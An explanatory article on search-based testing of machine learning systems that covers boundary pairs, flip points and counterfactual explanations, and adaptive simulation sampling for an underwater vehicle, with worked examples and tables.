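# Using Search to Find Decision Boundaries and the Features Behind Poor Machine Learning Performance

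## Boundaries, failures and search: the basic ideas

Search-based evaluation tests software, including machine learning systems, by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. A tester decides which conditions may vary, and an algorithm proposes combinations of them. A computer runs the system on each combination and scores the outcome. The algorithm then uses the scores to direct its next proposals towards conditions where the system fails or its behaviour changes abruptly. The system may be a single model, such as an image classifier, or a larger system that contains one, such as a car's emergency brake.

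The more familiar practice is to run the system on a fixed collection of examples and report the average. An average can be accurate and still hide what a user most needs to know. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and the images divide by lighting and weather like this:

| Condition | Images | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 600 | 7 | 98.8% |
| Day, rain | 160 | 3 | 98.1% |
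| Night, dry | 200 | 4 | 98.0% |
| Night, rain | 40 | 36 | 10.0% |

The detector is right on 95% of the images overall but nearly always wrong on rainy nights. Splitting the images by one variable at a time partly hides this, because accuracy is 83% on all night images and 80.5% on all rainy ones, which looks like two moderate weaknesses. Overall accuracy also depends on how often each scenario occurs. In a city where a third of all driving happened on rainy nights, a detector with the same error rates in each scenario would be right about 69% of the time. The frequency of each scenario in real use is called the operational distribution, and a test set may not match it.

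Anyone who already suspected rainy nights could find the bottom row by counting. With thirty variables instead of two, some of them continuous, nobody can draw up such a table, and the test set may contain no examples of the bad condition.

### Boundaries and faults

The scenario space is the set of all tests that a tester can build from the chosen variables and their allowed values. It has four members in the table, but it is usually far bigger. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an automatic brake in simulation by varying four features of the surroundings and five of the movement of a car and a pedestrian. The movement variables are continuous, so the scenarios cannot all be listed. Some combinations make no sense, and the tester writes constraints to exclude them. In the braking study, for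 example, a scene without fog must have the maximum visibility. A valid input is one that could occur in real use and whose correct answer someone knows.

A test also needs a way to decide whether a result counts as a failure, which testers call the oracle. The oracle may be a rule (the test fails if the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h) or a person looking at a photograph.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model switches from one output to another. If a lending model approves applicants whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.62, the boundary is the point 0.62. With two variables the boundary is typically a curve, and with three it is typically a surface. Any model that gives more than one answer has a boundary, so finding one doesn't show that the model is faulty. The boundary may, however, be in the wrong place. For example, if the bank's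 policy is to approve applicants who score at least 0.60, the model wrongly rejects those who score at least 0.60 but less than 0.62.

This way of looking at errors comes from testing ordinary programs. Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil set it out in a 1981 paper, which Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983) reprinted in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*. White, Cohen and Zeil called the boundary in the program as written the "given border" and the one in a correct program the "correct border". Their check for a straight border in two dimensions needs three test points. A and B lie on the given border, and C lies between them but a small distance ε to one side. If the program's output is right at all three, any correct border that differs from the given one must cross the segments AC and BC, so over that stretch the given border is off by less than ε. The argument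 assumes, among other things, that the correct border is also straight and that a point on the wrong side never produces the right output by coincidence.

Boundary value testing is the everyday form of the idea. Glenford Myers described it informally in 1979, and it later became part of software testing standards. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) gives the intuition that developers are more likely to make mistakes where the handling of inputs is supposed to change. Testers therefore pick inputs on either side of each boundary to check the behaviour of both groups and whether the boundary is in the right place.

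Two similar inputs on opposite sides of a boundary form a boundary pair. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, use the example of a function that checks e-mail addresses. It accepts an address whose first part is "a.b" and rejects one whose first part is "a..b". The pair shows where the output changes, but not whether it should change there. In this case, the published standard for e-mail addresses settles the question because it forbids two dots in a row. Many boundaries have no such standard, and a person still has to judge what the boundaries found by automated tools mean. To test whether a language model could do part of this work, Akbarova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write short explanations of twenty boundary pairs and asked 27 software professionals to rate them. Of the ratings, 63.5% were favourable. One explanation, for a pair of dates, contained a hallucination,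 and its median usefulness rating was 2 out of 5.

The given border is harder to find in a machine learning model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can read the condition "score at least 0.62" in the source code. A neural network's border depends on the joint effect of all its weights, and in practice a tester locates it by running the network. The correct border is often not written down either, and exists only as the answers an oracle would give. Myers's reason for looking near boundaries applies only in part, because no developer wrote the condition and got it slightly wrong. But if a border is a little out of place, the inputs that get the wrong answer are still the ones close to it.

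To find boundary pairs automatically, a search needs a number that is high for good pairs. Dobslaw and colleagues divide the difference between two outputs by the difference between the two inputs:

PDQ(a, b) = d_o(P(a), P(b)) / d_i(a, b)

Here P(a) is the program's output for input a, d_o is a distance between outputs and d_i is a distance between inputs. PDQ stands for program difference quotient, and it generalises the slope of a curve. The running example is a function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. It turns 9,950,001 into "10.0 MB" and, because of rounding, 9,949,999 into "9.9 MB". If the output distance is the difference in text length, these outputs are one character apart, the inputs are 2 apart, and the quotient is 0.5. The outputs for 2,099 ("2.1 kB") and 9,950,001 also differ in length by one character, but the inputs are almost ten million apart, so the quotient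 is about one ten-millionth. A search that ranks pairs by the quotient therefore keeps the close pair, which marks a real boundary where the program behaves correctly. For a classifier, if the output distance is 1 for different labels and 0 for the same label, the search prefers the closest inputs with different labels.

A performance boundary is a region of the scenario space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in how well the system performs. For example, moving a pedestrian's starting point by half a metre might turn a near miss into a collision. Decision boundaries and performance boundaries need not coincide. If someone gradually redraws a handwritten 1 as a 7, a good classifier changes its label at about the right point, so the input crosses a decision boundary while the classifier stays correct throughout. A failure region is a part of the scenario space where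 failures are common, described by conditions on the variables, such as "night and rain". A performance boundary runs along any sharp edge of a failure region.

### The cost of looking everywhere

Suppose the tester does not know the lending model's threshold. Trying 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on can take 1,000 tests to locate it to within 0.001. Bisection needs far fewer. The tester tries 0.5 and gets a rejection, so the threshold is higher. Then 0.75 gets an approval, so the threshold is lower, and the next test is 0.625. Each result halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after n tests the interval is 1/2ⁿ wide. Ten tests narrow it to just under 0.001.

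Bisection needs fewer tests than the grid because it uses each result to choose the next test, but it assumes that there is only one threshold. If the model also approved applicants between 0.3 and 0.4, the rejection at 0.5 would send the bisection upwards, and it would miss that range, which the grid would reveal. More elaborate searches also reduce the number of tests by making assumptions about the system, though these are usually harder to spot.

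Grids become impractical once there are several variables. Ten levels for each of five variables make 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. One run of the braking simulation took Ben Abdessalem and colleagues 1.2 minutes on average, so the full grid would take 120,000 minutes, or 83 days on one machine. It would still be coarse, because ten levels of car speed between 1 and 90 km/h are almost 10 km/h apart. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) cites an industrial satellite model that needs around 84 minutes to simulate a day, and the same grid would take about 16 years with that model. Using more machines shortens these times, but adding a sixth variable with ten levels makes them ten times longer.

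### The search loop

Most of the methods share one loop. The computer samples scenarios, runs the system on them, scores the results, uses the scores to choose the next scenarios, and repeats until the budget runs out. The first batch is usually random or evenly spread, since there are no results yet to learn from.

The fitness function is the score that a search tries to raise or lower. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021), a tutorial, treats it as a numerical stand-in for the tester's goal. A pass-or-fail result alone makes a poor fitness function. Suppose three simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian all end without a collision, with closest distances of 4 metres, 1.5 metres and 0.2 metres. An oracle passes all three, which gives the search no guidance, but the distances show that the last scenario is the place to look next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box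 Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes this miss distance as a common choice for collision avoidance. The survey defines the score so that a value below a fixed threshold means a failure and any other value means a pass, so finding a failure becomes an ordinary minimisation problem. However, a car that creeps past a pedestrian at walking pace also has a tiny miss distance, and a search that minimises distance alone may use up its simulations on scenes like that.

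Evolutionary search, best known in the form of genetic algorithms, works with a population of, say, fifty scenarios. Selection keeps the fittest, here those with the smallest miss distances. Crossover builds a new scenario from two survivors, perhaps taking the car's speed and the road shape from one and the fog and the pedestrian's speed from the other. Mutation then changes a value at random, such as the pedestrian's speed from 5 to 6 km/h. The computer runs and scores the new scenarios, then repeats the process. If high speed and thick fog are each somewhat dangerous, crossover can combine them even if nobody thought to test them together.

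The method assumes little about the system, but it needs many runs and can get stuck in a local optimum, where the system does worse than at any nearby point but not nearly as badly as it does elsewhere. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues warn that the search weakens in larger spaces with more variables, mostly for this reason. Some versions optimise several scores at once. The search can also find failures without showing everywhere they lie, because a population descended from one early success can easily cluster in one part of the area that produces failures. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that the failures a search finds should be spread over that whole area.

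Another method, surrogate-guided sampling, chooses each new test using a surrogate model, which is a fast model fitted to the results so far. The surrogate can predict the scores of thousands of untried scenarios in the time the real simulator takes to run one. The algorithm then runs the simulator on the scenarios that seem most useful, which may be those with the worst predicted scores, the least certain predictions, or predictions close to a boundary. It refits the surrogate with the new results and repeats the process. Bisection is a simple case of the same method. Its "surrogate" is the belief that one threshold lies somewhere in an interval, and the next test is at the midpoint, where the outcome is most uncertain.

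How much to rely on the surrogate is a design choice. Of the 14 methods Nejati and colleagues classified, eight used surrogates to estimate fitness without running the simulator, three to steer new tests towards promising regions, and three to choose among candidates. The designs that rely most on the surrogate run the real system only at the end, to confirm the surrogate's predictions. More cautious designs use the surrogate only to discard unpromising candidates, or fit several surrogates and run the real system whenever their predictions disagree. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, review a related family, learning-based testing, in which the algorithm looks for inputs likely to contradict the fitted model, adds the results and fits again, and can stop once the model and the program behave alike.

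### Random sampling as the baseline

None of this machinery is worth having unless it beats picking scenarios at random. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) takes up the advice of the computer scientist Paul Cohen that a sophisticated algorithm should face the simplest alternative, and cites a formula that indicates when the simple one is hard to beat. If a random test fails with probability p, the chance that n random tests include at least one failure is

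C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random testing needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails in 10% of the scenario space. It needs 299 runs if the system fails in 1% of the space, and 2,995 if it fails in 0.1%. At 1.2 minutes a run, these tests take 35 minutes, six hours and two and a half days. A study therefore shows very little by using a clever search to find failures in a system that fails one time in ten. Corso and colleagues note that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, and this is where guiding the search can help.

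A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, scenario space and oracle. The budget is usually a number of runs, but it should be computing time if fitting the surrogate is slow. The count of successes must also account for duplicates, since a hundred near-copies of one crash are less useful than ten different crashes. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of two automated driving systems, counts only valid and unique failures under a fixed budget. Its genetic search beat random search by a wide margin on both systems.

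Guidance does not always help this much. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches combinations of input perturbations at different severities for the best trade-offs between harming performance and keeping the input faithful to the original. On a summary score for how well each method recovered those trade-offs, its search reached 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random order. A greedy search, which is also guided and always moves to the best neighbouring combination, reached 0.557, so its gain over random order was only about a quarter as large.

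Results for ordinary software are similarly mixed. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a literature review, concludes that search-based methods are superior and that random testing falls behind as programs grow, with its coverage stagnating even given more time. But *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) cites evidence that random testing does at least as well as more sophisticated searches on container classes, the code for lists, sets and similar structures. In boundary testing, an early study by Hamlet and Taylor favoured random tests, but later studies contradicted it. Dobslaw and colleagues found that broad, simple sampling combined with their quotient produced interesting boundary candidates, and that more elaborate search improved on this only for certain programs.

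Both methods involve chance, so a single run of each cannot show which is better. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives Arcuri and Briand's rules for software engineering, which are to repeat the runs, compare them with a test that does not assume normally distributed results (the Mann–Whitney U test), and report an effect size. The usual effect size, Vargha and Delaney's, is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method does better than a randomly chosen run of the other, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Readers need the effect size to judge whether a difference matters, because with enough runs any difference becomes statistically significant. The guide also reports that when Klees and colleagues re-ran published comparisons of fuzzers, tools that test programs with unexpected inputs, they found that the time limit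 alone could change which tool won and that most of the published comparisons had used too few trials to support their conclusions.

### What it means to hold a feature responsible

Suppose most of the failures a search finds happen at night in the rain. The claim that rain is responsible can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Saying that rain is behind a model's failures may mean that the two are associated: among the tests run so far, failures are more frequent when it rains. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe their aim in these terms, as finding the conditions under which critical scenarios are "more likely to occur". Engineers can use an association to decide where to look, but it can mislead them. Rain may coincide with something else that causes the failures. If all the rainy images came from one camera, the camera could be the cause. The search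 also distorts the sample because it concentrates tests where it has already found failures. If it moved to rainy scenes early on, most of the failures it found will involve rain, even if snow is just as bad and was barely tested. Comparing failure rates instead of counts helps, provided there are enough tests in snow to estimate a rate.

The claim may instead be that the result is locally sensitive to the feature, meaning that a small change in the feature flips the result. A boundary pair that differs only in the amount of rain is direct evidence of this for that one scene, and it is hard to dispute. But near a boundary, small changes to many different features can flip the result. Suppose a lending model approves applicants when 2x + y is at least 1, and an applicant with x = 0.3 and y = 0.39 scores 0.99. Raising x by 0.005 or y by 0.01 would flip the decision, so it would be odd to call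 either one *the* reason for the rejection. For an applicant far from the boundary, neither change would affect the decision.

The most demanding reading is that changing the feature alone, with all else fixed, changes the failure rate over many scenarios. To test this for rain, one can run each scene in a set dry and again with rain, then compare the failures. If the error rates in the opening table had come from such an experiment, they would mean that adding rain raises the detector's error rate by 0.7 percentage points by day and 88 at night. So even a clean experiment yields no single effect of rain, because the effect depends on the mix of other conditions. Sometimes it is impossible to keep all else fixed. In the braking study's scenario space, removing fog forces visibility to its maximum, so nobody can measure what fog does while visibility stays low.

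In a simulator, a tester can replay a scene with one thing changed, such as the rain, to test whether it causes the failure. Existing photographs don't allow this, because nobody can retake the same picture with only the weather changed. Unless someone edits the images, they can only show that a feature is associated with failure.

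## Tabular classifiers: the smallest change that flips a decision

Boundary searches are simplest on classifiers for tabular data, in which each example is a row and each feature is a column. A loan application, for example, reaches the model as a row of numbers and categories, so a tester can change one entry, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Each run usually takes a fraction of a second.

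### Mapping the whole boundary

The ML Boundary Spanning Algorithm (ML-BSA) collects boundary pairs from all along a classifier's decision boundary. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, adapted it from the quotient-based search for ordinary programs. It needs the training data and a model that it can run, but no access to the model's internal workings. Each round has three steps:

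1. The algorithm picks two classes at random and draws a training example from each, such as one approved applicant and one rejected applicant.
2. It brings the two inputs closer together while the model still gives them different labels.
3. It decides whether the resulting pair should join the collection.

In the second step, the algorithm scores each pair by the program difference quotient, which is the output distance divided by the input distance plus a small amount that prevents division by zero. As long as the labels differ, closer inputs score higher. The algorithm searches by differential evolution, which starts with ten slightly different versions of the pair, builds new ones from the differences between them, and keeps those that score better. The search stops when the two inputs differ on every feature by less than a thousandth of that feature's range in the training data. For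 example, if ages run from 18 to 78, the two ages must be within about three weeks of each other.

The third step keeps the collection diverse, since many rounds could end on the same stretch of boundary. The collection holds a fixed number of pairs, such as ten. When a new pair arrives, the algorithm adds up each existing pair's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The pair with the smallest total contributes the least variety, and the algorithm replaces it with the new pair if the swap raises the collection's average total.

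Dobslaw and Feldt tested this on seven datasets, training a decision tree on each (a model that applies a series of tests to single features). Compared with keeping the first ten or twenty pairs found, the diversity rule made the average spacing 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, depending on the dataset, and more even. On the iris data (four measurements of flowers from three species), the average total rose from 2.23 to 5.22 with ten pairs, and its standard deviation fell from 0.79 to 0.22.

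The comparison gave the new rule an advantage, because it measured spacing, which the rule maximises, and because the version with the rule had 2,000 rounds to choose its pairs, while the other stopped as soon as its collection was full. Wide spacing also doesn't guarantee coverage, since ten pairs at the far edges of the input space would score well and could leave the middle empty. The experiment used decision trees, whose thresholds a person can read directly, and did not include the opaque models for which such a map would be most useful. Dobslaw and Feldt did not test whether the pairs help developers, which they leave to future work.

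Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, get by with simpler searches. Datamorphic testing makes new test cases by transforming existing ones, and they use it to walk from one class into another. They compare three strategies:

- **Random target** picks two existing cases and continues only if the model labels them differently.
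- **Directed walk** starts from one case and changes one feature in fixed steps until the label changes or the walk reaches its limit.
- **Random walk** does the same but picks a feature and a direction at random for each step.

All three then close in on the decision boundary by bisection, at each step keeping a half whose ends have different labels. For categorical features, the "midpoint" of two mushrooms keeps the values they share and takes the rest alternately from each mushroom.

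Zhu and Bayley trained 16 models on each of three datasets and measured how often an attempt ended in a boundary pair:

| Data | Directed walk | Random target | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality (11 continuous features) | 35.7% | 43.6% | 61.6% |
| Mushroom edibility (22 categorical features) | 4.1% | 25.2% | 25.9% |
| Bank customers leaving (19 mixed features) | 25.8% | 25.6% | 62.8% |

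The directed walk did badly on mushrooms because it only finds boundaries that can be crossed by changing a single feature, and the models' predictions rarely changed unless at least two features did. The random walk can change several features, but on mushrooms it needed an average of 92 model runs per boundary point, compared with 6 for random target. No strategy found a boundary in two of the bank models because they predicted that every customer would stay.

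ML-BSA and the datamorphic strategies are not designed to explain a particular decision. An engineer looking at one wrong answer needs the part of the boundary closest to that case.

### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on the boundary between two classes a flip point. Suppose a network has two outputs that add up to one, and z₁(x) is its score for the first class. The closest flip point to an input x is the point x̂ that solves this problem:

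minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = 1/2

With more than two classes, the two scores of interest must be equal and all the others lower. Extra constraints can keep ages positive or ensure that a person has exactly one marital status.

The method is closely related to counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. An example is the income that would have secured a rejected applicant's loan. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, object that the nearest input with a different label does not strictly exist, because there is always another one slightly nearer the boundary, just as there is no smallest number above zero. Using a point exactly on the boundary avoids this problem.

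The closest point on the boundary can be hard to find because a network's boundary can curve, so an optimiser may settle on a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) ran several optimisers on a network that separates ships from planes. The optimisers nearly always agreed, though for up to 5% of the images some found a closer point than others. Their agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them found the closest point. A common shortcut uses the network's slope at x to estimate the distance to the boundary, but for some images its estimates were too low by a factor of 20 or more.

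The difference x̂ − x shows how far each feature has to move, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary read the features that move most as the most influential. Their 2020 paper gives an example from a credit-risk dataset published by the scoring company FICO. The network rates the first person in the data a bad risk. At the closest flip point, after rounding to whole numbers where needed, five features differ noticeably:

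| Feature | Person 1 | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts (months) | 84 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24 |
| Months since last missed payment | 2 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the last year | 1 | 2 |
| Revolving credit burden | 33 | 8.5 |

The third row is strange because a more recent missed payment appears to help, and an engineer would want to find out why. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also computed constrained flip points, where only chosen features may change. Changing any single feature could not flip this decision, and only 29 of the 190 possible pairs of features could.

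Yousefzadeh and O'Leary rank features for a whole group by putting the moves x̂ − x into a table, with one row per example, and applying principal component analysis to find the direction that best summarises the rows. The features with the largest coefficients in that direction count as the most influential. They tried this on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with 86.1% accuracy on new cases. For moves from the lower income class to the higher one, the largest positive coefficients were for having a master's degree, having capital gains and working in the private sector.

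The distance to the closest flip point can also help identify likely mistakes. On a breast cancer dataset, this distance averaged 0.022 for the test cases that the network got wrong and 0.103 for those it got right. The network's confidence scores did not help identify the mistakes, because they were at least 97.4% for every one. However, the test set was a fifth of 569 cases and the accuracy was 94.7%, so the 0.022 average is based on only about six mistakes.

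### The ranking depends on the units

A linear classifier is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has weights (2, 1) and bias −4, so it computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 and accepts anything above zero. The input x = (2, 2) scores 2. The shortest way to the boundary runs along the weights, and the closest boundary point is

x̂ = x − (score / sum of squared weights) × weights = (2, 2) − (2/5) × (2, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)

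Feature 1 moves by 0.8 and feature 2 by 0.4, so feature 1 seems twice as influential.

If feature 1 is recorded in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, the same object becomes (20, 2), and the weights become (0.2, 1) to keep every prediction the same. The squared weights add up to 1.04, and the closest boundary point is about (19.62, 0.08). Feature 1 now moves by 0.38 and feature 2 by 1.92, so their ranking has reversed.

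So the features that change most depend on the model and on how distance is measured, including both the formula and the units. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes instead of the usual straight-line distance, only one feature changes. In the original units the nearest boundary point is (1, 2), so only feature 1 changes, and in the smaller units it is (20, 0), so only feature 2 changes.

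Wachter and colleagues ran into this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and their race. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one student whose predicted grade was above average, the answers under three distance measures were:

| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT |
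|---|---|---|
| (the student's actual values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, raw units | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

In raw units, the smallest change that flips the decision is mostly a change in GPA, to a value no student can have. After the features are scaled, the change is almost entirely in the test score.

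Raw units also affect ML-BSA. Its stopping rule accounts for each feature's range, but its diversity rule uses unscaled straight-line distance. On the census data, the average total distance with ten pairs is 373,263, and probably almost all of that comes from one variable, a statistical weight. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, analysing the same data, capped that variable at 2,000,000 and weekly working hours at 120. Pairs that are well spread by this measure could therefore all describe people who work the same hours.

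The usual remedy is to standardise by dividing each feature by its spread in the data. In the linear case, the size of each standardised move is then proportional to the weight times the spread. If the features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the products are 2 and 3, so feature 2 ranks first. Measuring feature 1 in millimetres doesn't change this, because its weight falls to 0.2 while its standard deviation rises to 10. But the ranking now depends on which data the spreads come from. In a population where both standard deviations are 1, feature 1 ranks first again. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders with different training data. One equates a year in the job with $5,000 of income and the other with $10,000, so they may give the same applicant different reasons.

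Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring how much money, effort or time a change would take. This ties the scale to something outside the dataset, but the amounts differ from person to person, and people may be unable to state them. The measure also suits advice better than diagnosis, because a feature that can't be changed, such as race, counts as infinitely hard to change and never appears in the answer, even if the decision largely depended on it.

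Limiting which features may change has a similar drawback, but it can also reveal an effect that an unrestricted search misses. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) examined a 25-year-old Black man with an 11th-grade education in the census data, whom the network placed in the lower income class. When all features could change, the closest flip point had an age of 30.3, and changing his race to Asian lowered this only to 29.9. Race made a large difference only when his education was held at 11th grade. In that case, the same change lowered the age from 41.9 to 32.4.

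### Linked features and impossible people

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can be unrealistic. Income and net worth tend to rise together, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that a flip point that changes only one of them may mean little. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who changes jobs to raise their income. This also resets their length of employment, so the lender may still reject them.

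Linked features distort rankings too. In the FICO data, three of the 23 features were nearly combinations of the others. A network trained on all 23 classified 70.79% of the test cases correctly, and those three had the most influence on flipping its decisions. A similar network trained without them did better, at 72.90%. When several columns carry nearly the same information, training can divide the weight between them in many ways, and the ranking depends on which division training happens to produce.

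The closest flip point may also not describe any real person. Even if a search allows only one value per category, values from different categories can contradict each other. Some of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's flip points combine the sex "male" with the family role "wife". Zhu and Bayley deliberately allow their searches to include people who are two metres tall and weigh 20 kg, since it can be useful to know how software handles bad data. But if a model makes errors only on people like that, the errors don't affect its performance in real use.

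More recent work checks plausibility by comparing the new point with real data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) includes the average distance to the nearest training examples among its measures. *CONFEX* (2025) uses an outlier detector, and also changes the original input slightly to see how much the explanation changes. Comparisons with real data catch implausible values such as a GPA of 8.4, but they can't establish that a person with the new values could exist, and the average distance again depends on how distance is defined. Even a plausible point isn't a valid test of the classifier until someone knows its correct answer.

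An implausible flip point can still expose a fault. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network on data from 30,000 credit card customers to predict who would default on their next payment, and it was right on 81.8% of the test cases. It predicted that a woman with a current bill of $3,913 would default. When only the current bill could change, the prediction did not flip until the bill reached −$2,310,000, so the network would still predict a default if she owed nothing. That prediction would be wrong, because a customer who owes nothing has nothing to default on.

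### From a flipped answer to a cause of failure

Of the three senses of responsibility, a flip point supports local sensitivity. It shows that a particular change to a particular input brings this model to the point of changing its answer, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it. The claim is about all the changes together, since for the first person in the FICO data, changing any one of the five features alone would not have been enough.

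A feature left unchanged can still be relevant to the model's predictions. In Wachter and colleagues' results with scaled distances, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. The same network, which plainly used race, produced all five predictions.

A flip point does not show that anything has gone wrong, since correct decisions have flip points too. To connect features with failures, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran their principal component analysis on only the training examples that the census network had misclassified. Being from the United States had the largest coefficient, followed by being a wife and having capital gains. They later repeated the analysis with another network that was trained on the same data and had almost the same test accuracy. For that network, age had the largest coefficient,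 followed by weekly working hours. These rankings describe what would change each network's wrong answers, but finding out whether a network is wrong more often about wives or older people would require comparing error rates.

One experiment in the 2020 paper comes closer to a causal test because it deliberately changed the training data. In the credit card network, age was the least influential feature. After Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of the younger customers from the training set and trained a new network, age rose to third. When they added flip points with altered ages to the training data, labelled to push the boundary away from the real customers, age fell to eleventh. The ranking therefore responded to a known change in the data. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 80.83% to 80.9%, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did not compare error rates for younger and older customers.

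## An underwater vehicle: where small changes alter the mission outcome

A tabular classifier gives one answer per row, and a tester can collect thousands of answers in seconds, but an unmanned underwater vehicle makes a long series of decisions before anyone can judge how well it did. It may have to reach several waypoints (set points on its route), avoid obstacles and save enough fuel to get to a recovery point, and these aims can conflict. Live trials are slow and expensive, so testers can run only a few. The *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), the US Department of Defense's guide to testing autonomous systems, recommends extensive simulation alongside live tests.

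The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help test ranges choose their live trials. RAPT runs the vehicle's software on many simulated missions and looks for performance boundaries. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which a vehicle must reach a waypoint on the far side of some obstacles. When the horizontal coordinate of one obstacle is 0.80, the vehicle has a collision. Moving that obstacle to 0.79 closes a narrow channel and leaves the vehicle more room to manoeuvre. The vehicle then avoids the collision, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and heads for the recovery point. It misses the waypoint in both cases, but the operators recover it in the second.

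RAPT treats the software as a black box. It sets up a scenario, runs the mission and reads the scores, so it works the same way whether programmers wrote the decision rules or a model learned them. The vehicle software in these studies was mostly hand-written. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) used Tangent Bug, a simple obstacle-avoidance algorithm, and deliberately kept it naive so that there would be boundaries to find.

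The method assumes that the software stays the same between tests. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a doctoral dissertation, describes trying RAPT on a vehicle that could keep learning. The choice of tests strongly affected what the vehicle learned. Some ways of choosing them made it more robust, but with others its learning failed to converge.

### Choosing the next mission to simulate

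The test engineer first decides which conditions may vary and how to score a mission. Suppose there are two conditions, the position of an obstacle and the strength of the current, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The vehicle reaches its waypoint if it comes within 15 metres. Six simulated missions give these results:

| Scenario | Obstacle position | Current | Closest distance to waypoint | Reached? |
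|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3 m | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 m | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4 m | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 410 m | No |
| E | 0.80 | 0.20 | 395 m | No |
| F | 0.90 | 0.80 | 420 m | No |

RAPT works in two phases. In the first, adaptive sampling, it uses a surrogate model to decide which missions to simulate next. The surrogate is very simple: to judge an untried scenario x, it looks at the k most similar scenarios that the simulator has already run. It then calculates

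I(x) = V(x)^g × D(x)^v

V(x) is the variance of the neighbours' scores, D(x) is their average distance from x, and g and v are weights the engineer can adjust. A high variance means similar missions ended differently, so a boundary probably runs nearby. The distance term stops the search from using all its runs on a stretch of boundary it has already sampled well.

Here is the calculation for three candidates, with k = 3, both weights set to 1, and a score of 1 for reaching the waypoint and 0 for missing it:

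| Candidate (obstacle, current) | Nearest scenarios | Variance | Average distance | I(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.55, 0.20) | C, D, E | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Q (0.60, 0.70) | F, D, B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| R (0.00, 0.50) | A, B, C | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

The search would run Q next. P's neighbours disagree just as much, but they are much closer to it, so a test there would add less. In practice, RAPT draws many random candidates, runs a batch of those with the highest values, adds the results to its records and repeats.

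The rule can miss a small failure region surrounded by successes. Candidate R is as far from earlier tests as Q is, but its three neighbours all succeeded, so its value is zero. If the vehicle failed at R for some unrelated reason, the search would find that failure only if a test landed there by chance. Some evenly spread sampling reduces this risk. When Mullins prepared scenarios for a sea trial, 30,000 of the 150,000 simulations went to a global search and the rest to the adaptive one.

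The 2017 version of RAPT used a more elaborate surrogate, a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every untried point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. RAPT favoured points where the predicted score changed steeply and the uncertainty was high. But the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so it is too slow for hundreds of thousands of missions, whereas looking up neighbours takes far less computation.

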